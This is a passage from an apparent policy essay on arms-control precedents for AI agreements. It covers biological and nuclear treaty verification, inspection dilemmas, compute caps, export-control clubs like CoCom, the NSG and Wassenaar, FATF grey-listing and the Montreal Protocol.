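The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. Members are supposed to send annual reports on their laboratories and disease outbreaks, and the convention's support unit had three full-time staff when Wasil and colleagues wrote. A member that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where the five permanent members have vetoes.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention while building a secret weapons programme. Biopreparat, the organisation that ran much of it from 1973 to 1991, employed more than 50,000 people and produced large quantities of anthrax and smallpox, some of it for delivery by intercontinental missile. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and the convention gave nobody the right to inspect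 the site. Western intelligence learned how big the programme was from Vladimir Pasechnik, who defected to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, who left for the United States in 1992.

Wasil and colleagues attribute this failure to the lack of verification. Inspectors would surely have made it harder to hide 50,000 people, but they might not have been enough. Iraq concealed most of its biological programme for years from inspectors with far greater powers than treaties normally allow.

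In the 1990s governments tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. Experts began examining possible methods in 1991, and negotiators later produced a draft protocol, which the United States rejected in 2001. The American ambassador, Donald Mahley, said a cheat could still conceal significant work in undeclared facilities. The United States also worried that inspections would expose companies' secrets. The inspections may have been both too weak to catch cheats and too intrusive for companies. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on what arms control can teach designers of AI agreements, reports that negotiators also disagreed about biodefence and export controls. The other governments could have adopted the protocol among themselves, but they let it drop.

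### Nuclear tests

Nuclear explosions shake the ground, so other countries can often detect them. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban, but seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, rather than results from seismology. The treaty the two countries signed that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

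Opponents of a complete ban later argued that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The technique was real, but it was unclear how well it would work in practice. Opponents assumed it would work well and treated any remaining chance of cheating as disqualifying. Supporters stressed how difficult it would be and what would happen to a country caught trying. Similar arguments will probably come up over AI, where critics can always suggest another way to hide a training run.

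The Group of Scientific Experts, which began in 1976 on Sweden's initiative, spent two decades developing and testing ways to monitor a ban on nuclear tests. Negotiators used its work in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. The treaty is not in force because 44 named countries must ratify it first, and several, including the United States and China, have not. Its signatories built the monitoring network anyway. About 300 stations monitor the ground, sea and air for shock waves or sample the air for radioactive material. They detected all six of North Korea's announced tests, including the first, in 2006, which had an explosive yield of less than a thousand tonnes of TNT.

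The network is less reliable for very small explosions. American officials have accused Russia of conducting some, and the network cannot confirm or rule them out. On-site inspections might help, but they can start only once the treaty is in force, and 30 of the 51 members of its executive council would have to approve each one. A country accused of testing would therefore need far fewer supporters on the council to block an inspection than a country accused under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

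This precedent is partly encouraging for a club, because governments that had not agreed to be bound were still willing to pay for monitoring, and even a small signatory gets the data. But unlike an underground nuclear test, a training run produces no seismic signal, and instruments in a distant country can't detect it.

### Why innocent states refuse inspection

Coe and Vaynman try to explain why states make so few arms agreements when these could save them so much money. They think secret cheating only partly explains this, because a state could prove its innocence by letting inspectors look wherever they wanted. But those inspectors would also learn things that would help their own government win a war.

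In the model, one state might arm secretly, and a rival wants to stop it. This example uses invented numbers and leaves out the model's discounting of the future. Suppose an attempt to arm lowers the state's payoff by 1 and has a 10% chance of success in each period. Success is worth 50 more than getting caught, so the expected gain from an attempt is 0.1 × 50 − 1, or 4. The state also loses a deal worth 10 if the attempt succeeds, because everyone then sees the new weapons, or if it fails and inspectors detect it.

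If inspectors detect a share *p* of the failed attempts, the expected loss is (0.1 + 0.9*p*) × 10. This equals the expected gain of 4 when *p* is one-third, so inspectors must detect at least a third of failed attempts to deter cheating. If success were worth 80, the expected gain would be 7 and they would have to detect at least two-thirds.

Now suppose that inspections thorough enough to detect more than half of failed attempts would reveal so much about the state's defences that the rival would prefer to attack. If the prize is 50, the two sides can agree on inspections that detect between a third and a half. If it is 80, no level of inspection is both thorough enough for the rival and safe enough for the inspected state, so even an honest state would have to refuse the inspections that could prove its honesty. If inspections revealed only whether the state was complying, the two sides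 could reach a deal however large the prize.

Coe and Vaynman give the example of Iraq after 1991. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam's palaces and at the security office that hid the weapons programmes and protected him. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Recordings of Saddam's meetings show officials worrying that inspections would endanger the regime. American leaders took the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

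Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would not have happened without this conflict between transparency and security. That seems too strong, because inspectors returned in November 2002 and could enter the palaces, yet the United States invaded four months later. But their explanation of Saddam's behaviour is convincing, and it gives reason to doubt that a refusal to admit inspectors proves a violation.

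The same conflict helps explain which arms states have managed to limit. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 needed no inspectors, because battleships took years to build and spies could see them in the shipyards. Britain resisted inspections of its other forces partly because inspectors would have seen how weak it was. In the early 1980s the United States demanded the right to inspect Soviet missile facilities "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not accept Soviet inspections of its own plants on the same terms. For the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, it proposed close inspection of only one production site. A sensor there would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

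Iran's recent experience has made the problem worse. Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, Libnanews reports, but the Israeli attack prevented the visit, and the IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is. The EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, says inspectors could return to Iran's nuclear facilities without technical difficulty. But Iran has told the IAEA that inspectors cannot resume work until the American military threat is lifted, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). Iran may have other reasons for keeping them out, but a country whose declared sites have just been bombed is understandably reluctant to say where the rest are.

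### Civilian and military uses

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe argue that the severity of this conflict depends partly on the technology itself. Nearly every military technology also has civilian uses, but technologies differ in how easily an outsider can tell the two apart and in how widely armed forces and industry use them. Inspectors need to see more when military and civilian uses look alike, and what they see reveals more about things the agreement doesn't cover when the technology is widely used.

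Vaynman and Volpe looked at 24 technologies and counted 29 cases, because some technologies changed over time. The table gives examples.

| | Easy to tell military from civilian use | Hard to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Limited range of uses | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with various kinds of monitoring | Nuclear and chemical technology: agreements with intrusive inspections |
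| Wide range of uses | Warships, aircraft and armoured vehicles: agreements that rely on spying or restricted inspections | Cyber weapons, drones since 2006 and space technology since 1970: no agreements; biotechnology since 1953: a ban without verification |

Anti-satellite weapons are a good example of the bottom-right group, the "dead zone". A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, so the superpowers could not verify a ban without inspecting each other's spacecraft. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that such inspections could disclose too much. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed.

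Civilian and military nuclear technology also look much the same, since one plant can enrich uranium for either purpose. But nuclear technology is fairly isolated from a state's other military and industrial activities. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors working for the IAEA would steal industrial secrets. They raised no wider security objection and saw that inspections could assure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

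Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone and predict "insurmountable challenges" for efforts to control it. This is a forecast rather than a finding, because AI is not among the 24 technologies. Their scores also don't explain why they put modern biotechnology in the dead zone and chemical technology outside it, or why only the chemical convention has inspectors. Both technologies score as hard to distinguish, little used by armies, and common in civilian industry. Scale may be part of the answer, since an army needs tonnes of a chemical agent but can grow a biological one from a small sample. If so, a high compute cap might resemble the chemical case, and a cap that a few hundred chips can exceed might resemble the biological one.

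### What would inspectors see in a data centre?

A compute cap avoids part of the problem that Vaynman and Volpe describe. It would apply equally to an army and a drug company, so inspectors would not need to know what a model was for. Coe and Vaynman note that governments in the 1920s and 1930s could similarly have banned all motor vehicles instead of trying to tell military ones from civilian ones. That ban would have been easier to check, but countries would have lost their tractors and lorries. A compute cap would also sacrifice some civilian uses, though on a smaller scale.

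Inspectors would inevitably see more than the size of a training run. Daley notes that a large cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes as well as training. The chip counts and network records that inspectors need could reveal how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power in a crisis and what would slow it down. Even a bare series of compliance reports might reveal how often a developer runs experiments. A rival could store any of this data and analyse it years later with better AI.

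*Better Monitoring and Better Spying (2021)* argues that technology that improves monitoring can also improve espionage. Daley thinks this could become a vicious circle for AI, in which governments restrict access because they fear spying, the restrictions leave doubts about compliance, and domestic opponents use those doubts to demand still more access.

Governments could reduce the danger by keeping large training runs in buildings used for nothing else, as most countries already do with nuclear work. They would lose some flexibility, because operators like to move chips between jobs. They could also use equipment that reports only whether a run complied, like the missile sensor. Daley wants the inspected country to be able to check what this equipment records and transmits, but acknowledges that nobody knows whether this is possible against a hostile state. The cryptographic proofs described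 earlier are meant to achieve the same result, but a training run could reveal far more than the outside of a missile.

The nuclear analogy fits hardware best, since an agency could account for chips much as the IAEA accounts for uranium. Coe and Vaynman observe that inspectors can check a ban on producing fissile material more easily than a ban on turning it into a weapon, because production takes large plants a long time, while weaponization can happen quickly at many small sites. Inspectors could likewise check large training runs more easily than later fine-tuning or use.

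Enriched uranium leaves particles that a swab can pick up years later, whereas a computation leaves only records, which the owner may be able to erase. The 108 hours allowed in a challenge inspection are probably too few to remove every trace of a chemical weapons plant, but more than enough to stop a training run, copy the model's weights and wipe the chips. Inspectors would therefore need tamper-resistant equipment in place before the violation, and at an undeclared site they would have none.

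Inspectors would also have less time to detect violations of an AI limit. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of bomb-ready uranium within about a month. A thousand H100s could exceed MIRI's proposed cap in about the same time, and a larger cluster could do so much faster, so monthly inspections would suit only a much higher cap. A developer that surrenders a forbidden model may also have kept a copy, whereas a thief can't keep uranium that inspectors have recovered.

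There may be another reason, based on Coe and Vaynman's model, to expect trouble with low caps. They point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons would matter less. Similarly, one secret training run might give a cheat only a modest lead if a cap let every major country keep powerful AI, but a much larger lead if the cap held them all far below what their chips could achieve. The lower cap would therefore need more intrusive inspections.

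Countries monitored battleships without anyone's permission, but AI is harder to monitor this way. Satellite images cannot show whether the chips at a large site are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Countries could check a limit on the size or number of data centres from outside, but such a limit would restrict most uses of AI, including harmless ones, and few governments would accept it.

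Another option is a neutral inspectorate. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could see everything and report only whether the state was complying. Middle powers might supply the inspectors for an agreement between the United States and China. Both sides would have to believe that the inspectors would report violations and could protect both sides' secrets, and Iraq's experience with UN inspection teams gives them reason to doubt that.

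### How much did the agreements owe to the superpowers?

The NPT could not have been made without the United States and the Soviet Union, which submitted identical drafts in 1967. Some scholars cited by Vaynman and Volpe argue that the two colluded to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons and coerced other countries into joining, while others emphasise the concessions that countries without the bomb obtained in return. The treaty obliged those countries to accept inspections but let the five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons. An AI treaty on this model would let the United States and China keep developing frontier AI while every other country accepted inspections, which is roughly the opposite of what a club of middle powers would want.

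Superpower sponsorship did not always make a treaty stronger. In the late 1960s, Britain proposed a ban on biological weapons that would have let the UN Secretary-General investigate alleged attacks. The United States and the Soviet Union took over the negotiations in 1971 with a joint text that left out this provision.

The two superpowers' 1990 agreement to stop producing chemical weapons and destroy most of their stocks did much to bring about the chemical convention. Syria joined only after the United States threatened air strikes and then negotiated terms with Russia. Australia, a middle power, wrote a compromise text in 1992 that brought the chemical negotiations close to an end. When India blocked the test-ban treaty in 1996, Australia took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3.

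Middle powers have therefore drafted treaties, developed monitoring methods and rescued negotiations. A club of them could start similar, valuable work on AI without waiting for the United States or China. But the superpowers wanted some version of all four treaties when the negotiations ended, and the one time the United States turned against an inspection system, in 2001, the other states gave up. Four cases cannot prove that middle powers would always fail without a superpower's support. But in each of the several instances where a superpower opened its own weapons sites to foreign inspectors, it had agreed to do so, usually because its rival was doing the same.

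## How have supplier clubs controlled dangerous technology?

A country that refuses inspectors may still need to buy machines, materials or chips from abroad. In a supplier club, exporting states agree on a list of dangerous goods, and each requires its companies to get a licence before exporting them. The exporters need neither a universal treaty nor the consent of the country they are worried about.

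| | CoCom | Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 1949–94 | Since 1974 | Since 1996 |
| Members | 17 at the end | 48 | 42, including Russia |
| Main targets | The Soviet bloc and other communist states | Countries without full IAEA inspections, except India | No named countries |
| Needs every member's agreement | Lists, and exceptions for particular sales | Rules and lists | Lists only |
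| Legal status | Informal understanding | Political commitment | Political commitment |

### CoCom

The United States and its allies created CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes it as a "gentlemen's agreement" whose members remained legally free to ignore its decisions. Its control lists were secret, partly to shield governments from opposition at home.

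Members mostly complied because they shared an adversary and because the United States pressed them. Under a 1951 law, it denied aid to any country that let strategic goods go to the embargoed states. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, it persuaded its allies to stop making exceptions for sales to the Soviet Union. An expert panel of the US National Academies observed in 1987, in *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*, that the allies often argued about which goods to control, but nobody had seriously disputed that Soviet purchases of advanced technology were a military threat.

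CoCom was an informal body, but its unanimity rule let any member veto an ally's exceptional sale of a listed item. The rule also let one member keep an obsolete item on the list after all the others wanted it removed. The panel thought this encouraged governments to support such controls in name only and enforce them laxly. Members took ten years to agree on which computers to deny to the Soviet military.

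CoCom had no inspectors and a permanent staff of about a dozen, and Wrubel reports that it had no computer system before 1976. Exporting governments could ask a buyer's government to certify that goods had arrived and would not go on to the Soviet bloc, but few checked for themselves. The panel called exports to third countries the weakest link, because a machine sold legally to a neutral country could end up in Moscow.

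The best-known breach of CoCom's controls began in 1981, when the Japanese company Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian arms manufacturer Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk started selling the Soviet Union advanced milling machines and the equipment to control them. The machines could shape large propellers precisely enough to make submarines quieter. Toshiba Machine got its export licence by describing them as a simpler model. An employee of the trading company that arranged the sale eventually reported it to CoCom, but Japanese officials accepted Toshiba Machine's denial and took no action until the United States supplied more evidence.

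In 1987 Japanese police arrested two Toshiba Machine executives, who later received suspended sentences. A court fined the company 2 million yen, a tiny fraction of the sale's value, and the government barred it from exporting to communist countries for a year. The US Congress imposed much harsher penalties in 1988, banning imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading subsidiary for three years, and barring federal agencies from buying from their parent companies.

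CoCom itself punished nobody. A speaker at a Heritage Foundation discussion pointed out that American law could not have prevented Toshiba's breach, because only Japanese law applied to the company at the time. American penalties could still make Japan take its own law more seriously. Nearly three years after the affair, a National Academies report found that Japan appeared committed to far more rigorous controls than ever before. The breach therefore had consequences, but mainly because the United States, the leading power, was also an enormous customer.

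It is harder to say how much CoCom slowed the Soviet Union. A National Academies report cites Soviet estimates that about 70% of the items their collection programme acquired in the West between 1976 and 1980 were subject to export controls. This shows that the controls leaked badly, but not how much of what the Soviets wanted was kept from them. The Soviets also copied much of what they obtained, including IBM mainframes, and a copy usually comes years after the original. The Toshiba machines are unclear evidence too, since Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived.

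American experts disagreed at the time about how well the controls worked. The Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds* reported the 1987 panel's finding that they had cost the country 188,000 jobs and $9 billion a year without significantly improving national security. A Pentagon official replied in the same newspaper's *High-Tech Curbs Backed* (1987) that they were "a very effective program". The panel's chapter on CoCom is less negative than the newspaper suggests. It objected mainly to the extra controls that the United States imposed on trade with its own allies, and judged the shared system "reasonably effective, albeit imperfect", which seems about right given that the club's aim was delay.

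### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. *The multilateral export control regimes*, by Brockmann and Héau, recounts that seven supplier states responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). Its members drew up a "trigger list" of nuclear goods, which they would export only if International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards applied. A country could still accept inspectors at an imported reactor and make bomb material in one it had built itself.

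The Nuclear Suppliers Group was largely inactive from 1978 to 1991, while Iraq bought equipment for its secret nuclear programme from Western companies. In 1992 the members agreed that a country without recognised nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all its nuclear material before it could buy anything on the trigger list. They also adopted rules for dual-use equipment, which has both civilian and military uses, and began notifying one another when they refused a licence, which makes it harder for a company refused in Germany to place the same order in France.

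The notifications that members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group share are a more reliable record of the sales they refuse than of the sales they quietly approve. The group has no auditors and no penalty for members that break its rules. In 2001 Russia supplied fuel for India's Tarapur reactors despite objections from most members.

The 1992 rule also blocked a 2005 agreement by the United States to resume civil nuclear trade with India, which had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and would not open its weapons facilities to inspectors. An exemption needed the consent of all 45 members. Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and a few others wanted conditions, such as an automatic end to trade if India tested another bomb. They consented on 6 September 2008, after heavy American lobbying and a statement from India repeating its voluntary moratorium on tests. India put 14 of its 22 power reactors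 under safeguards.

The exemption gave India most of the treaty's commercial benefits without requiring it to give up its weapons, even though India had been the reason for founding the group. Supporters could say that the exemption brought more reactors under inspection and that India had not spread nuclear technology to others. China later sold Pakistan two more reactors, claiming that an agreement made before it joined the NSG covered them. Other members disputed this but could not stop the sale.

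Consensus rules give small members formal protection, since New Zealand can block a decision just as the United States can. But in 2008 several small states gave in even though they had a veto, a clear principle and one another's support. A club that gives every member a veto may therefore end up with rules that only a powerful member can change.

The embargo did hurt India. By 2008 a uranium shortage had cut its power reactors to roughly half capacity, which helps explain why it wanted the deal. But India had tested nuclear weapons again in 1998, and Pakistan, which bought centrifuge parts piecemeal from foreign companies, followed within weeks. A weapons programme needs far less uranium than a fleet of power stations, so an embargo can leave power stations short of fuel without preventing a country from building bombs. An embargo on chips could likewise keep a rival from building huge clusters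 but fail to stop it getting the few chips needed to break a low compute cap.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The Soviet collapse left CoCom without an adversary, and its members wanted to ease Russia's access to high technology. They began negotiating a successor in November 1993, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, and closed CoCom the following March. Russia became a founding member of the successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its members try to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of weapons and dual-use goods anywhere, rather than in a named enemy state.

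The Wassenaar Arrangement has much looser rules than CoCom, which it replaced. Members agree on control lists by consensus, but each government decides alone whether to license a sale, and members can't veto one another's exports as they could under CoCom. Members report transfers twice a year, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023), so they learn about one another's conduct largely from what each chooses to disclose.

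When a group decides by consensus, one member that always objects can block every proposal. But even if no member is hostile, consensus is difficult in a group as large as Wassenaar. If each member had an independent 2% chance of objecting to a proposal, it would pass about 71% of the time among CoCom's 17 members and 43% among Wassenaar's 42.

Since invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia has repeatedly vetoed new controls on emerging technology in the Wassenaar Arrangement. The other members cannot easily expel it, because its removal would require its own consent. According to an analysis summarised by WorldECR (2024), Russia stays partly for the status and partly to prevent others from using the arrangement against it. Members evidently cannot agree on quantum computers or advanced chips, but they can still agree on some other technologies. At the December 2025 meeting in Vienna, members including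 both Russia and Ukraine updated entries on lasers, cameras and parachutes, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025).

Like-minded members have responded by adopting the blocked controls themselves. In September 2024 the United States made it easier to export certain emerging technologies to countries with equivalent controls, and any state could qualify by changing its law. France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden have adopted national lists, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. EU law also lets a member state require licences for items on another member's list, as Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains.

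The EU then made such controls common to all its members. The European Commission may add items to the EU list only to reflect commitments that member states have accepted under treaties or as members of the export-control groups, according to Akin Gump's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List*. On 23 May 2025 the member states confirmed that they had accepted commitments to control items that Wassenaar had not agreed to list. The Commission treated this as sufficient and added quantum computers and very powerful chips to the EU list that autumn.

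The member states accepted further commitments in April 2026, and the resulting controls took effect on 20 November, according to the National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026). The new controls cover more chips for data centres and several kinds of equipment for making the most advanced chips. Nvidia's H100 already exceeded the performance threshold set in 2025, and the older A100, by its published specifications, falls within the performance range that the new controls add. The Commission says the commitments were accepted "within the Wassenaar Arrangement", according to the Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential*, but the arrangement's members never jointly agreed to them.

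Like-minded states can thus get around a veto. Inside the EU, the resulting controls are binding law, which none of the three clubs could produce, but states outside it are not obliged to match or keep them. National lists can also differ, which gives buyers a reason to look for the country with the loosest controls. The older export-control groups have still survived, and SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a review by the Stockholm peace research institute, found no significant effort to dismantle them in 2025.

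The restrictions on Russia since 2022 are some evidence of what a coalition can do without consensus. The United States, the EU and their partners started with the export-control groups' lists and added to them. SIPRI found that the restrictions clearly disrupted the flow of parts to Russia's defence industry, including parts it could not obtain at home. But Russia apparently continued to acquire many of these items in countries that had not joined the restrictions. CoCom had the same problem with third countries, but there are now many more places to buy electronics.

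### Restraining buyers or restraining members

None of these clubs limits what its own members may build. CoCom did not limit the power of American computers or the number of American missiles. The NSG includes all five recognised nuclear powers, and none had to give up a warhead to join. A member gives up some sales, and in return its rivals advance more slowly and it keeps the technology for itself. Governments readily accept that bargain, which may be why they haven't needed treaties to make it.

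A limit on frontier AI would have to restrain the producers. If the United States and China formed a club like the Nuclear Suppliers Group and refused to sell chips to anyone else, their own developers would stay as free as under a treaty modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and would face less competition. That might reduce the risk of misuse by a third country, but it would do nothing about a race between the two.

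The clubs' record is therefore poor evidence that governments would agree to limit their own AI developers, which would require a larger sacrifice. In the ten-state example, each member had to give up 10 by restraining its developers. A supplier that refuses a sale might give up 1, and might even come out ahead if the refusal preserves its lead.

American and Chinese developers depend on chips and machines from other countries, so a club of middle powers could in principle restrict them as CoCom restricted the Soviet Union. But the United States, the other superpower, organised CoCom's embargo and punished companies that broke it. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement have also restricted exports to a fellow member, Russia, but they had to act outside the arrangement, and the United States was again among the leaders.

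Outsiders also resent restrictions that burden the members so little. SIPRI reports that in November 2021 China narrowly won a UN committee vote on a resolution aimed at export controls. China and several developing countries have since complained that the clubs unduly restrict exports for peaceful purposes. China has an obvious interest in saying so, but a developing country that wants chips for its hospitals could reasonably ask why the states with the most AI should decide whether it gets them.

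### Could controls on inputs make a later agreement checkable?

Even if export controls do not limit producers, they could help inspectors enforce an agreement that does. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's trigger list is a good model because sellers make inspection a condition of the sale. Governments that export chips could similarly require buyers to register each chip, allow checks on its location and report any resale, without first agreeing on a compute cap. If the United States and China later wanted a cap, inspectors would already have a register and fewer untracked chips to look for.

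TSMC makes most of its chips in Taiwan, so even a chip designed in California for a data centre in Texas usually crosses a border. Export officials could therefore record most of the chips that go to American developers. But they normally require the least information about exports to friendly countries. The EU, for example, has a standing authorisation for eligible exports to nine destinations, including the United States, so a company that meets its conditions needs no individual licence. To record the chips, officials would have to collect more information about trade with the United States, and at present they have little reason to.

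Export controls that go too far can also make a later agreement harder to verify, because a country that cannot buy a technology has more reason to make it. The Soviet Union copied foreign computers, and India built its own reactors and kept several of them away from inspectors. If a country built a chip factory to escape an embargo, its chips would not appear on the exporters' register, and the embargo would have given its government a reason to keep them off any other register. Selling chips on condition that their owners register them may therefore do more for verification than refusing to sell them.

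The buyer also has to believe that the register is for verification. A government that has spent years under export controls meant to hold it back will probably suspect that a register of its chips will be used to target the next round of controls. The exporting states could reduce this suspicion by registering the chips in their own data centres on the same terms. They would give up some secrecy but no computing power. They would also open their own use of the technology to inspection, which CoCom, the NSG and Wassenaar have not required of their members.

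## How have economic and environmental bodies made outsiders comply?

A club that wanted to limit frontier AI would have to get outsiders to follow its rules, not just keep goods from them as supplier clubs do. Some economic and environmental bodies have done this with non-party measures, which are trade or financial restrictions that a club applies to states outside it. These measures worked fairly well against money laundering and very well against the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. When governments tried something similar with a carbon price for ships and a minimum tax for multinational companies, the United States objected. It has delayed the carbon price by at least two years and won an exemption from most of the tax.

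### The Financial Action Task Force

The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to combat the laundering of drug money. It has about 40 members, including the United States and China, and nine regional bodies extend its standards to more than 200 countries and territories. The standards are 40 recommendations that no treaty obliges countries to follow. Under them, countries should, for example, make banks identify their customers and report suspicious payments, and be able to find out who really owns a company.

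Officials from other countries review each country in turn. They compare its laws with the recommendations, then judge separately whether the laws work, using evidence such as prosecutions and confiscated money. A country with poor results normally gets about a year to improve. If it doesn't improve enough, the FATF can put it on the "grey list" of countries that, according to La Trobe University's *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024), have failed to follow the recommendations properly but have promised to fix the problems by agreed dates. The worst cases go on a blacklist, and the FATF asks all countries to take countermeasures against two of them, North Korea and Iran.

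Most of the cost of grey-listing comes from banks, because the listing itself doesn't formally restrict payments. A bank in a small country usually makes dollar payments through an account at a larger bank in a financial centre such as New York. The larger bank has to answer to its own regulators for any illicit money passing through the account, and the penalties can be huge (HSBC paid the American authorities $1.9 billion in 2012). Suppose the larger bank earns $200,000 a year from the account, and a listing forces it to spend $300,000 a year on extra checks. It will probably raise its fees or close the account, even though no government has told it to.

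This largely solves the problem of who will punish outsiders. A bank saves money by closing a loss-making account, unlike a state that refuses to sell chips, so it has a reason to act even if it doesn't care about money laundering.

### How much does a listing hurt?

*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, estimates that grey-listing reduces the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of GDP. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Verastegui Lira, 2026) finds a smaller effect, with banking and capital inflows falling by between 1.3% and 2.6% of quarterly GDP.

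The effect of grey-listing is hard to measure because the FATF doesn't choose countries at random. A country with corrupt officials and weak courts is more likely to be listed, and investors might avoid it anyway. Banks may also act during the review, before the FATF announces its decision, so comparing the weeks before and after the announcement would miss part of the damage. Verastegui Lira makes both this comparison and a longer-run estimate, and finds a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points at the time of listing.

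According to *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, only 40–70% of the lost inflows return after the FATF removes a country from the list, apparently because banks are slow to reopen relationships they have ended. A country that expects to be listed therefore has a strong reason to avoid it, but a country already on the list gains less by complying than it lost by being listed.

*FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2021), a draft conference paper, reports results that cast doubt on the idea that banks explain the FATF's influence. La Trobe University's study suggests one way to reconcile the evidence. It reports that people have used stories about possible economic harm to push countries to comply, and that businesses and civil-society groups sometimes pressed their own governments this way. A finance minister who expects a listing to be ruinous may change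 the law to avoid it, even if the actual loss would have been small. The threat would then work only as long as ministers believed it.

Morse (2019) makes the best-known case for the market explanation in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*. She argues that banks and investors treat the FATF's list as credible information about risk, and that governments competing for capital respond by changing their laws. She finds that listed countries became more likely to criminalise terrorist financing in the way the FATF recommends. According to UCLA's summary of her later book, banks in listed countries lobby hard for new laws because they are losing access to foreign lending. Pakistan fits this account well. The FATF grey-listed Pakistan in 2018, when the country badly needed foreign loans, and removed it in 2022 after it completed 34 agreed actions.

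### Do governments apply the laws they pass?

A government that wants to get off a list may pass whatever law the reviewers ask for and then neglect to enforce it. The FATF's figures suggest this is common. In 2022, it found that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and rules, up from 36% in 2012. Yet it rated almost every country it had assessed as low or moderate on how well banks and other businesses prevented money laundering.

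This objection seriously weakens the claim that the FATF has succeeded, but does not refute it. Police and prosecutors can use a law that was passed for the wrong reasons, and the reviewers look at practice as well as statutes. But reviewers can easily read a law, whereas nobody knows how much money criminals launder, so the FATF can reward countries for passing laws much more reliably than for reducing laundering. A grey list of countries that fail to regulate AI developers would probably have the same weakness. Many governments would pass a law requiring tests before release, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether anyone had enforced it.

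The FATF also treats powerful countries more gently. It suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 but did not blacklist the country, although Ukraine had asked it to. Its reviewers found in 2016 that the United States did not meet the recommendation on company ownership at all, but the FATF has never listed the United States. Even if it did, an international bank could hardly stop dealing in dollars. Listing therefore works best on countries that need foreign banks more than those banks need them.

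### The Montreal Protocol

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. Chlorine from these gases destroys the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet radiation, which causes skin cancer. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. They later agreed to phase them out completely, and gave developing countries until 2010 to finish. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined the protocol.

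The Montreal Protocol contains several provisions that would suit an AI club. It took effect only when at least 11 states accounting for two-thirds of the world's CFC consumption had ratified it. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-parties in 1990, and later had to stop exporting CFCs to them and buying their products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A non-party that could show it was obeying the limits was exempt from these bans.

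The trade ban made staying out more expensive as membership grew, much as the penalties did in the ten-state example. It also stopped CFC producers from moving to a non-member country and selling back to their old customers. Members lost very little by imposing the ban because they were giving up CFCs themselves.

Members also agreed in 1990 to create a fund, paid for by rich countries, that covers developing countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. Developing countries got ten more years to meet the targets. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after both had made clear that they wanted money. Since the trade ban and the fund arrived at about the same time, it is hard to say how many countries would have joined for either alone.

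All this was easier because substitutes for CFCs were on the way. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, said in 1986 that it could develop alternatives in about five years if there was a market for them, and in 1988 it announced it would stop making CFCs. A ban on CFCs created demand for the substitutes, which DuPont could sell at a higher price. The United States had already banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978, so American industry also had a reason to want foreign competitors under the same rules.

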